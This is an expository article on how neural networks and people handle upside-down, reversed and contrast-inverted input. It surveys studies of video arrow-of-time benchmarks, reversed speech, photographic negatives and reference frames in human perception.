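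Reversed text and the reversal curse are often discussed together because training on reversed text is a proposed cure for the curse. Reversed by word, "Mara Venn wrote The Glass Kite" becomes "Kite Glass The wrote Venn Mara", so a model trained on this sentence must learn to predict the composer from the opera. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a model trained to produce text from the end to the beginning and reports that it can make the inferences that forward models miss. However, a forward model might read reversed sentences well despite having the curse, and curing the curse might not enable a model to read them, so a test of one is little evidence about the other.

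## What do video and speech played backwards test?

An upside-down photograph of a cup still shows the same cup, but a video played backwards can show a different event. A falling cup becomes a rising one, and someone opening a door becomes someone closing it. Frame order is part of what a video depicts, just as word order is part of what "dog bites man" means. When reversal changes the event, a good model's output should change too, and it is a warning sign if it doesn't.

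Reversing a video changes the correct answer to some questions but not others. Whether the video contains a door has the same answer in both directions, but the answer to whether the door is opening flips. Suppose researchers ask questions of the second kind about reversed videos but still score against the original answers. A perfect model would get every question wrong, so a large drop in a model's score would be a good sign.

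### How well people notice

People often miss the reversal too. In *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*, Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023) showed people 360 short clips of everyday scenes and asked them to judge as quickly as they could whether each was playing forward or backward. They made errors on 39% of the reversed trials and 9% of the forward ones, because they tended to answer "forward". They usually recognised forward clips faster, but for some events, such as free fall, they recognised reversed clips faster.

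The direction of time can matter even when the orientation of the picture doesn't. In *Recognising the dynamic form of fire*, people watched two-second clips of a hearth fire and could tell whether the clips were playing forwards or backwards. Turning the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had no detectable effect. But when the picture changed only ten times a second, people did no better than chance, so they must have relied on fine details of the movement.

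### AoT-PsyPhyBENCH

*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduces AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, a test for vision-language models built from Hanyu and colleagues' clips. "AoT" stands for "arrow of time", the physicists' term for the difference between past and future. The model has to classify each three-second clip as playing forwards or backwards.

Three raters had sorted the original clips by type of movement. Matta and colleagues dropped the ones with back-and-forth movement, which can look natural in either direction and on which people scored only 61%. They kept five categories:

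- people, animals or vehicles moving forwards
- objects in free fall
- explosions and spreading particles
- someone dividing something by hand or with a tool
- someone adding to or building something by hand

Removing the 148 clips with back-and-forth movement from the 360 left 212 clips, or 424 videos including the reversed versions. Matta and colleagues also describe the remaining clips as ones on which people clearly agreed, but removing back-and-forth movement accounts for the whole selection. This removal raised the human score from 78% to 89%. Leaving out ambiguous clips is reasonable, but it means the human score comes from the kinds of event people find easiest.

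The table shows the percentage of videos that people and some of the models got right. Matta and colleagues report the overall percentages, but for each direction they give only an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The forward and reversed percentages are approximations calculated from those scores.

| Viewer | Forward | Reversed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 80 | 89.2 |
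| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 54 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 42 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 16 | 56.1 |
| o3 | 92 | 18 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 16 | 52.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 22 | 83 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people on forward videos, but only because it answered "forward" nearly every time. Qwen2-VL always answered "forward", much as Molmo seemed to classify every rotated photograph as upright. Cosmos-Reason1 tended to classify videos as reversed, probably because its training included about 30,000 pairs of forward and reversed clips. People also favour "forward", but they still correctly identified about four fifths of these reversed videos.

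Most of the models received only two or four frames per second, which would not be enough for people to tell whether a video of a fire is playing forward or backward. But missing frames can't explain GPT-4.1's low score, which was 60.1% with four frames per second and 60.6% with all thirty.

The models often recognised the event but not that it was running backwards. One reversed clip showed two men arm-wrestling. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described the match correctly, reported nothing odd about it and answered "forward". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and, when asked to explain, pointed out that one man's arm started almost flat on the table and then rose.

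Longer reasoning didn't help. Gemini scored 61.1% with the least reasoning and 58.7% with the most, a difference of about ten videos that could be chance. Two small Qwen models still scored about 50% after training on up to 5,000 labelled examples. Matta and colleagues conclude that current models lack a basic grasp of cause, continuity and irreversibility. The scores alone don't show this, because a model could also fail if information about frame order never reached the part that produces the answer.

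### Questions that don't depend on order

Many tests of video understanding can't show whether a model uses the order of the frames. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions about forward, reversed and shuffled videos, without changing the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on five of the tests.

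| Test | Forward | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 83.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| NExT-QA | 81.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| PerceptionTest | 68.8 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| TempCompass | 73.9 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| TVBench | 54.7 | 33.7 | 42.3 |

Reversing the videos cut this model's score on TVBench by 21 points, to about chance, though the model would have looked insensitive to order if tested only on VITATECS. Reversal also lowered scores more than shuffling did on TVBench and TempCompass. This makes sense if the model uses the order of events, because a reversed video supports the opposite answer, while a shuffled one only makes the order unclear.

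But the same model failed when Xue and colleagues joined a clip to its reversed version and asked which of the two was playing backwards. It gave the same answer whatever the video showed, so it scored about 50%. A model can apparently track the order of events but fail to detect which order is natural.

To find questions that depend on order, Xue and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer for the forward video (p) and for the reversed one (p̃). Their temporal divergence score is

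TDS = Σ p ln(p / p̃),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose a question has two answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the forward video. If these become 0.3 and 0.7 for the reversed video, the score is about 0.53. If they become 0.75 and 0.25, it is only about 0.007. The average was 0.04 for VITATECS and 0.55 for TVBench. Because the score comes from models, it can miss a question that depends on order if the models ignore the order.

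*ArrowGEV* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find when an event such as "opening a door" happened in a video. In the reversed video, the door closes, so there is no such event to find. The model still tended to pick the part where the original event was running backwards. This is a good example of indifference, but a request to find an event implies that there is one, so the model may have just given the closest match.

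### Rewarding different answers

Xue and colleagues also developed a training method, ArrowRL, that rewards a model for describing forward and reversed videos differently. For each training question, the model writes eight answers about the forward video and one about the reversed video. Each of the eight then receives a reward:

reward = similarity to the reference answer + α × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed video).

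Training makes the answers with the highest rewards more likely. The weight α is normally 0.5. It becomes 0 if the answer for the reversed video is too close to the reference answer, because the order of the frames then probably doesn't matter.

In one example, a woman puts a piece of cheese on a table, and the model describes the reversed video as someone picking the cheese up. An answer about the forward video that mentions "arranging" cheese gets 0.6 for differing from that description, while one that mentions "placing" it gets 0.8. If both are equally close to the reference answer, at 0.7, their total rewards are 1.0 and 1.1, so the method favours the answer that describes the direction of the movement. Without the reward for closeness to the reference answer, a model could do well just by giving different answers for the two videos, whether or not they were true.

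Xue and colleagues tested ArrowRL on their own benchmark, AoTBench, which includes judging direction, matching videos to captions, and 1,800 questions with high divergence scores. ArrowRL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 56.2% to 60.7%. Without the reward for being different, the average was 55.6%, so that reward seems to matter.

The largest gains need a different explanation. Qwen2-VL-7B's score for judging direction rose from 52% to 73% on clips from the UCF101 collection, and from 50% to 69% on clips from another source. But the researchers had trained it on this task with about 1,100 UCF101 clips, and the reward for being different doesn't apply to that part of the training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same training on the task and reached only 55% and 51%.

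### Where models lose the direction of time

A video-language model usually has three parts. An encoder turns the frames into embeddings, a projector converts these into fewer tokens, and a language model uses the tokens to write an answer. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, looked for where the model loses information about the direction in which the video plays.

A small classifier was trained to tell forward from reversed videos using only an encoder's output, then tested on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH. It scored 85.0% and 88.8%, close to the human score, with two versions of V-JEPA, an encoder that processes several frames together. It scored about 50% with encoders that work mainly on individual frames, including those in the Qwen models.

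That second result may partly reflect the classifier, which combines all the embeddings into a weighted sum that doesn't depend on their order. If an encoder processes each frame separately and doesn't mark when it occurred, a reversed video produces the same embeddings and so the same sum. The three-pixel classifier with weights (1, 0, 1) similarly gave an image and its reverse the same score. A language model that received the frames in sequence could in principle do better, but the complete Qwen models also stayed at about 50% after training on the same videos.

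Even an encoder that represents direction well is not enough. The classifier scored 81.1% with an early version of the InternVideo2 encoder, but a complete model built on a later version scored 50.0%. Han and colleagues traced the loss partly to the projector. The encoder produces embeddings for 16 moments, each covering a grid of 16 by 16 positions, and the projector has to reduce these 4,096 embeddings to, for example, 256 tokens. There are several ways to do this:

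| Projector | Moments × positions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every moment and merges positions | 16 × 16 | 92.0 |
| Merges moments and keeps more positions | 4 × 64 | 78.8 |
| Q-Former, which summarises the whole video with learned queries | Not separate | About 50 |

All three projectors pass on the same number of tokens, so the important difference is whether they keep information from different moments separate. These scores are for the early version of the encoder. The complete model that scored 50.0% used a Q-Former.

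The other cause was the training in matching videos with text that turned the early encoder into the later one. In the later version, the classifier could still detect the direction from the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to 49.5% in the last layer. The Thatcher effect similarly faded in the last layers of Jacob and colleagues' object-trained network. The later video encoder still kept some information about direction that the small classifier couldn't detect, since a language model with a better projector reached 73.1% using that encoder.

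Han and colleagues then combined the early encoder, a projector that kept every moment, and training on forward and reversed videos. The resulting model scored 98.1% on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, well above people's score. Some of its training videos came from Moments in Time, which is also the source of the benchmark's clips, and Han and colleagues don't mention removing those clips. But a similar model trained on videos from another collection scored 95.1%, so any overlap can't explain most of the result.

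The comparison with people is still uneven, because the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled videos, while people had no such training and had to answer quickly. The model learned to recognise reversed video very well, but this training evidently did little for its understanding of video in general. Its scores rose by at most 1.3 points on TVBench and by up to 6 points on questions about the direction of movement.

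### What similar embeddings mean

An encoder that gives a video and its reverse nearly the same embedding may not represent the direction of time. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared several encoders by measuring the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance used for faces, so identical embeddings score 1.

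On short videos of people handling objects, the similarity between forward and reversed videos was 0.41 for the V-JEPA 2 encoder, 0.62 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 to reconstruct hidden pixels, and VideoPrism to match videos with text and fill in hidden parts. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2's kind of training makes an encoder much more sensitive to the direction of time.

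The similarity scores are weak evidence for this, because the researchers compared the embeddings position by position, and reversal puts the last moment of a video where the first one was. Suppose an encoder processes each moment separately, without any information about time, and represents three moments as (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Comparing the forward and reversed videos position by position gives similarities of 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.33. That is lower than V-JEPA 2's score, even though this encoder doesn't represent the direction of time.

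A high similarity score is ambiguous too, because a model's embeddings may change little for any change to the video. VideoPrism gave a similarity of 0.85 for reversed videos, but it also gave 0.86 when a single repeated frame replaced the whole video and more than 0.77 for pure noise. The 0.85 therefore doesn't show that VideoPrism is insensitive to time order in particular.

Classifiers trained on the embeddings provide better evidence. Alrasheed and colleagues trained one for each encoder to name the action in a video, then checked how its answers changed when the video was reversed. If the classifier detects direction, "open fridge" should become "close fridge", not "wash plate". In a separate test, a simpler classifier had to tell apart opposite actions on the same object. The table shows the results for a set of kitchen videos.

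| Encoder | Similarity of forward and reversed | Changed answers that became the opposite action (%) | Opposite actions told apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.37 | 77.1 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.57 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| VideoPrism | 0.85 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

V-JEPA 2 did best on every measure, so it probably represents direction better than the others. But it led VideoPrism by only about five percentage points in telling opposite actions apart, a test on which guessing would score 50%. VideoPrism also beat VideoMAEv2 on that test, although VideoPrism's similarity score suggested that it was the least sensitive to direction. Even this test doesn't isolate time completely, since the last frame of a video may show whether the fridge ended up open or closed.

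Alrasheed and colleagues also combine the first two measures into a single score:

score = share of changed answers that became the opposite × (1 − similarity).

For the kitchen videos, this gives 0.489 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.063 for VideoPrism, nearly an eightfold difference. Most of that gap comes from the similarity scores, since the share of opposite answers differs by less than a factor of two.

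An encoder could distinguish opening from closing by the direction in which a hand moves, without representing anything about causes, so these measures don't show that an encoder understands why a cup falls. They also don't show that V-JEPA 2's training method explains its lead, because the encoders were also trained on different videos and at different resolutions. The amount of training data seems a less likely explanation, since an earlier V-JEPA trained on about a tenth as many clips was just as sensitive to reversal.

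### Speech played backwards

With speech, it matters a great deal whether researchers reverse a whole recording or short segments of it. Suppose a recording consists of eight sound samples:

original: 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8

whole recording reversed: 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1

reversed in segments of two: 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7

Reversing the whole recording puts the end of the sentence first and also reverses each speech sound, so "dog" doesn't become "god" as it would in writing. Cutting the recording into short segments and reversing each one in place leaves every sample close to where it started. A syllable often lasts about 200 milliseconds, so with 50-millisecond segments the syllables stay in order and only the detail within them changes.

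Saberi and Perrott (1999), in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*, found that people could still understand a sentence perfectly when every 50-millisecond segment was played backwards. With segments of about 130 milliseconds, intelligibility fell to about half.

Local and full reversal of speech test different things. Locally reversed speech contains the same words in the same order, so a good speech recogniser should give the same transcript, just as a good face recogniser should give the same name for an inverted face. A fully reversed recording no longer sounds like those words. People can't transcribe it either, so a network's failure to do so is little evidence that it recognises speech in a shallower way than they do.

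Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2023), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested speech networks on locally reversed speech and several other distortions. Like people, the networks recognized speech well when the reversed segments were short and did worse as the segments grew longer. They could show this pattern without processing speech as people do. Reversing a segment doesn't change its total energy at each frequency, so a network that relies mainly on how this energy changes from one segment to the next could tolerate short reversals.

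The networks failed on a different test. When speech is too fast to follow easily, inserting short silences helps people understand it again, even though the speech between the silences is still fast. None of the networks recovered in this way. Testing local reversal alone would not have revealed this difference between people and networks. These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to current speech models.

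## When does a failure on inverted input show shallow pattern matching?

A failure on inverted input is evidence of shallow pattern matching only if the network can do the task with familiar input and nothing else about the test explains the failure. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The inverted input still contains the information needed to answer, and the correct answer is the same as before.
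2. The network answers correctly when the input is upright.
3. It answers wrongly when the input is inverted.
4. Nothing else about the test explains the difference.
5. Therefore, the network's correct answers relied on features tied to the familiar form.

The first premise is true of a photograph of a chair, but false of a handwritten 6 or a reversed video of someone opening a door. Researchers can measure the second and third directly. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because they can only rule out explanations they have thought of.

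The conclusion applies to one trained network on one task. A network of the same design might do better after different training.

Testing people on the same inputs helps check the first premise. If people can answer, the inverted input still contains the necessary information and the question makes sense. The table shows which conclusion each combination of results supports.

| | Network succeeds | Network fails |
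|---|---|---|
| People succeed | The network's answers depend on something that inversion leaves intact, though perhaps not on what people use | The best evidence of shallow pattern matching, if researchers have ruled out other causes |
| People fail | The network uses information that people can't, perhaps because it trained on such inputs | The network may depend on the familiar form as people do, or the input may no longer contain the answer |

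Upside-down faces are hard for both people and face-trained networks, so they don't show that the networks are any shallower than people.

### Photographic negatives

Contrast reversal is a clear example of a change that people can handle but a network can't. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*). They also asked ten people to identify traffic signs without telling them that some of the images were negatives. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

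| Pictures | Network, ordinary | Network, negative | People, ordinary | People, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs in colour | 98.5 | 12.7 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Traffic signs in grey | 98.1 | 12.3 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 34.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 84.0 | 47.9 | not tested | not tested |

Colour can't be the main problem, because the network did just as badly with grey signs. Hosseini and colleagues think the variety of the training pictures matters more. Birds come in many colours, so a network trained on bird photographs learns to rely less on colour, while traffic signs of one type all look much the same.

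The people had an advantage over the network because they could look at examples of all the signs while they answered. Someone who realises that the colours are wrong can search for another clue, such as an octagonal shape that only one sign has, but the network had to pass every picture through the same fixed filters. The human scores therefore show that the negatives contained enough information to identify the signs, but not that people recognise a negative sign as directly as an ordinary one.

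The researchers suspected that training had failed to teach the networks the concepts behind the pictures. Their next experiments suggest a less drastic explanation. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three networks of the same design on handwritten digits:

| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary digits (%) | Correct on negatives (%) |
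|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits only | 99.5 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary digits and negatives | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary digits, and negatives labelled as the next digit | 99.5 | 0 |

The networks had learned three different rules, but this couldn't be seen from their scores on ordinary digits. The last network's score of zero doesn't indicate a lack of ability, since its training labels marked a negative image of a 3 as a 4. Scored against those labels, it was right 99.5% of the time.

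The team then trained a network on all the ordinary digits and on negatives of nine of them. It recognised 97.7% of the negatives of the tenth digit, so it had learned to ignore contrast even for a digit it had never seen as a negative. With small photographs, the same method raised the score on the left-out class from 38.7% to 75.8%. The method worked only with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Without it, the score on the left-out digit was zero.

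Perin and Deny's networks didn't manage this with rotation. They saw the other digits at every angle but still did badly on upright 5s. Contrast reversal may be easier to learn because a network can undo it entirely in the first layer. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model* (2016) proves this for LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, when it subtracts the average brightness from its input. Take three pixels with brightnesses of 40, 200 and 60. Their average is 100, so the differences from it are

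(−60, 100, −40).

In the negative, the pixels become 215, 55 and 195. Their average is 155, and the differences are

(60, −100, 40).

When pixel values are centred on zero, a negative has the same values as the ordinary picture with opposite signs. Reversing the sign of every weight in the first layer therefore gives the rest of the network exactly what it would have received from the ordinary picture. So a network can fail on negatives even though its later layers would need no change to recognise them. The failure shows that its answers depended on contrast, but not that it had learned nothing about the shape of a 3.

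All of these networks were small and are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Why success doesn't prove depth

A classifier that only counts dark pixels loses no accuracy when pictures are turned upside down, but reversing their contrast would expose it. Suppose dark stars cover 30 pixels of a 100-pixel picture and dark moons cover 20, and the classifier answers "star" whenever it counts more than 25. In the negatives, the stars have 70 dark pixels and the moons have 80, so it calls everything a star.

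BagNet is a more realistic example. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built this network to recognise objects from small patches without using their arrangement. For each patch, BagNet calculates how strongly it suggests each kind of object, then averages over all n patches:

score for a class = (1/n) × (score from patch 1 + … + score from patch n).

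The order of the patches does not affect the sum. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a whole one. Yet with patches only 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, BagNet's top five answers included the correct name 87.6% of the time. Some of its clues had little to do with the object. For example, it often identified a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

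Brendel and Bethge did not test BagNet on upside-down pictures. Inverting a picture moves each patch to the opposite side, which doesn't affect BagNet's output, but it also turns the patch itself upside down. BagNet's accuracy could therefore drop a lot on inverted pictures, or hardly at all if it had trained on upside-down copies. In neither case would it use the way an object's larger parts fit together, so researchers can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone whether a network does.

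Scrambling a picture is a better test for shallow pattern matching than inverting it, and in this test a high score suggests shallow matching. VGG-16's score fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on scrambled pictures that kept their local texture, although people find such pictures much harder to recognise. The comparison with people favours the network, because the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's own internal responses.

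Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule, adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not attribute a network's success to a high-level ability if a shortcut explains it adequately. They describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

### Other reasons for a failure

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends similar caution about failures. He distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop things only because they can't yet control their hands well. A network may likewise fail a test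 for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned.

The table lists the main alternatives to shallow pattern matching and a control for each.

| Possible cause of the failure | Control |
|---|---|
| The network can't do the task upright either | Check that its upright score is well above chance |
| It has never seen inverted input | Train it on inverted examples of some classes and test it on others |
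| Inversion or reversal disrupts the encoding of the input | Reverse whole tokens instead of letters, or test whether a simple classifier can find the answer in the encoder's output |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Explain that the input may be inverted, specify which answer counts, and try several wordings |
| The network habitually answers "upright" | Use equal numbers of upright and inverted inputs and report the scores separately |

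Missing experience is only partly an alternative explanation to shallow pattern matching. Hosseini and colleagues' first digit network depended on the contrast of its training pictures, even if it had no reason to learn anything else. But if training on other classes removes the failure, that counts against the stronger claim that such networks can only match familiar patterns. Training directly on inverted faces, as Dobs and colleagues did, is a weaker control, because a network may just learn what those faces look like upside down.

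Firestone gives a similar example about texture. Most networks labelled a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". After training on pictures whose texture did not indicate the correct label, they labelled it "cat". Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, doubt that training explains all of the difference between networks and people. They describe networks that had learned to rely on shape but still favoured other features, such as the colour of one segment, when trained on a new set of objects. People given the same objects relied mainly on shape. Training can evidently change which features a network uses for one set of pictures without giving it a general preference for shape.

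An unclear question can also hide a model's ability. For example, "What does this say?" has two reasonable answers, 6 and 9, if the picture shows an upside-down 6. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that the incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities.

A failure may also reflect the answers available to the network, since one with a fixed list of labels can't output "a chair, but upside down". Firestone describes an experiment in which people had to choose from a network's labels for pictures that looked like meaningless patterns. They agreed with the network more often than chance, even though nobody would normally label such a pattern "crossword puzzle". Bowers and colleagues reject the suggestion that people and networks process these pictures alike, and cite a later study that found they don't.

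Some failures remain after these checks. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance, even though the pictures were clear and both answers were available. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked the ability.

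Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks might not need feedback connections for visual reasoning, although earlier researchers had suggested that they did. Bowers and colleagues replied that reported successes at judging shapes as "same" or "different" came from test pictures very similar to the training ones, and that networks often failed when the new shapes looked different.

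### Controlled experiments and benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues object more generally to benchmarks that average over many kinds of picture. Brain-Score, for example, rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Some of its pictures show objects in different orientations, but it combines the results into a single number. Averages like this can hide a drop in accuracy on inverted objects. If one network recognises 95% of upright objects and 55% of inverted ones, and another recognises 75% of each, both average 75%.

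Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and conclude from their review of such experiments that neural networks account for almost no findings from psychology. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the work on upside-down faces, in which researchers controlled both the training and the orientation and repeatedly found an inversion effect in networks like the one in people. But Bowers and colleagues are right that a similar result doesn't prove a similar process.

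Published replies accept many of the failures but draw different lessons from them. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, note that networks used to rely on texture but some now favour shape about as much as people do, and they expect other limitations to disappear in the same way. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, by contrast, see networks' strategies becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. They call for better learning algorithms as well as better data. Slagter (2023) wants a more fundamental change, because people perceive actively, guided by what they already know, and don't just respond to incoming images.

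Wichmann and colleagues could be right, and so could Linsley and Serre, since a network can do better on a test by using a method less like a person's. A newer network that does as well on inverted input as on upright input doesn't necessarily recognise objects as people do, and its success doesn't change what an older network's failure showed about the older network. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that networks will play an important part in modelling human vision, but they still disagree with their critics about how to judge the resemblance between the two.

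### Are people shallow too?

The five-step argument also applies to people. Yin's students understood the task, and inverting the faces removed no information, but the students remembered inverted faces much less well than upright ones. If doing worse on inverted input proves shallow pattern matching, then people recognise faces by shallow pattern matching.

Anyone who concludes that failure on inverted input shows shallow pattern matching in networks but not in humans is holding networks to a higher standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other minds or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

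One reply is that human expertise is also partly tied to familiar forms, as the experiments with dog experts and budgerigar breeders suggest. But a person can recognise a friend in poor light, with a new haircut and from an unfamiliar angle, and still struggle to recognise them in an upside-down photograph. A skill can therefore depend on orientation without being shallow in every respect. On this view, researchers should specify which changes a network can't handle, rather than call the whole network shallow or deep.

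The other reply is that people can recover. Ollikka and colleagues' participants often misidentified objects in unusual poses after a brief glimpse, but got nearly all of them right when they had unlimited time to look. An ordinary image network processes each image only once. This reply is stronger for objects than for faces. Yin's students had three seconds to study each picture, longer than Ollikka and colleagues' participants typically took to answer, and still had trouble with inverted faces. But the tasks differed, since Yin's students had to remember individual faces and the others only had to name objects.

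People also improve with practice. If people are allowed to practise, a fair comparison should allow the network further training. If they are allowed extra time, it should allow the model extra processing or a tool for turning the picture. Researchers also need to check whether further training makes the network worse at other tasks. When Hosseini and colleagues retrained a network only on negatives in 2017, it got better at negatives but worse at ordinary pictures. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained on both kinds did well on both.

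### Designing a better test

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct answer and be difficult for most current models. The last condition helps researchers find weaknesses, but it can make a comparison with people unfair, as Ollikka and colleagues' choice of pictures did.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network recognises everyday objects by features tied to their upright position. They could collect a thousand square photographs of each of 40 kinds of object that have a usual way up, such as kettles and chairs, and set some aside for testing. They would remove any test photograph if people couldn't name the object in it when it was shown upside down, even with unlimited time.

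They would then train ten networks on upright pictures of all 40 kinds, and ten more on the same pictures plus inverted pictures of 20 of those kinds. Both groups would have the same design and number of training steps. Training ten networks per group would show how much the results vary between training runs. The main test would use new pictures of the other 20 kinds, which neither group had seen upside down.

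The researchers could cut each test picture into tiles to test the orientation of an object's parts separately from their arrangement. In this simplified example, each picture has four tiles, and A′ means tile A turned upside down.

| Version | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A B | C D |
| Tiles moved | D C | B A |
| Tiles turned in place | A′ B′ | C′ D′ |
| Whole picture inverted | D′ C′ | B′ A′ |

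In practice, 49 tiles would work better, each 32 pixels wide, about the size of BagNet's patches. Cutting up a picture creates false edges, so the same thin grid should be drawn over all four versions.

A network that relies on separate patches should do about as well on the version whose tiles are moved but not inverted as on the original. A network that recognises whole objects in any orientation should do well on the original and the fully inverted picture, but badly on the two versions in between.

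People would choose from the same 40 names, some after a brief glimpse and others with unlimited time. Each person would see only one version of each photograph, so they couldn't recognise it from an earlier trial. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine* points out that people, unlike algorithms, tire during a long experiment, so their sessions would need to be short.

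Suppose the first group of networks gets 90% of upright pictures right and 45% of inverted ones, where guessing would give 2.5%. These networks rely on features tied to the upright position. If the second group gets 85% of the inverted pictures right, networks of this design can learn to disregard orientation for kinds of object they have never seen upside down, so the first group failed because it lacked experience with inverted pictures. If the second group also stays near 45%, its extra training taught it only what particular kinds of object look like upside down. If it scores 85% on inverted pictures but almost as high when the tiles have only moved, it has learned to recognise patches in either orientation rather than whole objects.

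## Where does the comparison with embodied perception break down?

An image file has a fixed top, its first row of pixels, and inverting the image moves that row to the bottom. For a person, "upside down" depends on the frame of reference. When someone lying on a sofa looks at a standing friend, the friend's face is sideways relative to the viewer's eyes but upright relative to gravity and the room.

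Psychologists call these standards reference frames. In everyday life they usually agree. According to *Reference Frames and 3-D Shape Perception of Pictured Objects*, when they conflict, the one that matters most depends on the picture, the task and the instructions. *The Thatcher illusion: Rotating the viewer instead of the picture* (Lobmaier and Mast, 2007) describes an example from the psychologist Irvin Rock. A square turned by 45 degrees looks like a diamond. When Rock tilted the viewers by 45 degrees instead of the square, the image in the eye was about the same, but they still saw a square.

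People know which way is up partly from what they see, such as a tree trunk rooted in the ground. They also sense gravity with the vestibular system in the inner ear and feel pressure on their skin, as *The A-Effect and Global Motion* explains. Even with these senses, people lying on their side in the dark make systematic errors when they judge whether a line is vertical.

An image network receives none of these bodily signals. It can use visible cues in the scene, such as a floor or a horizon, but it often can't tell a turned camera from a turned object. Suppose a photographer uses a level camera to photograph an acrobat hanging upside down in front of a plain wall, then photographs her standing up with the camera upside down. The two pictures are much the same apart from details such as her hair and the shading, but nobody in the room would confuse the two situations.

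Gravity affects the training pictures indirectly. Photographers usually hold their cameras level, and phones record the direction of gravity so that software can display a picture the right way up. "Upright" in a collection of photographs therefore mostly means upright relative to gravity, although the network itself cannot sense gravity.

### Tilting the observer

Most experiments on inverted faces can't separate a face's orientation in the eye from its orientation in the room, because people sit upright in front of an upright screen. A simple way to separate them is to look between one's legs. In *The Model 2.0*, Cottrell describes how the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler did this while an assistant held up a picture of a face. The face looked strange when the assistant held it the right way up and normal when it was upside down. Köhler concluded that orientation in the eye mattered, not orientation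 in the room.

Troje (2003), in *Reference Frames for Orientation Anisotropies in Face Recognition and Biological-Motion Perception*, reached the same conclusion with a more careful experiment. People judged whether two faces, shown one after the other, belonged to the same person. Troje turned the faces, the observers or both by 90 degrees, and only the orientation of the faces relative to the observer affected performance.

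Davidenko and Flusberg (2012), in *Environmental inversion effects in face perception*, suspected that this large effect had hidden a smaller one. They had people lie on their side with their head in a horizontal rest. Faces that were upright or upside down in the room were then sideways relative to the person's eyes, so any difference in performance between the two had to come from their orientation relative to the room or gravity. Other faces were upright or upside down relative to the eyes, and so sideways in the room.

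Some volunteers judged whether high-contrast black-and-white faces looked happy, sad or angry. Others tried to remember photographs of men. Memory scores are in d′, where zero means guessing.

| Orientation of the face | Expressions (% correct) | Memory (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Upright relative to the eyes | 94 | 1.47 |
| Inverted relative to the eyes | 70 | 0.64 |
| Upright in the room | 84 | 1.00 |
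| Inverted in the room | 80 | 0.76 |

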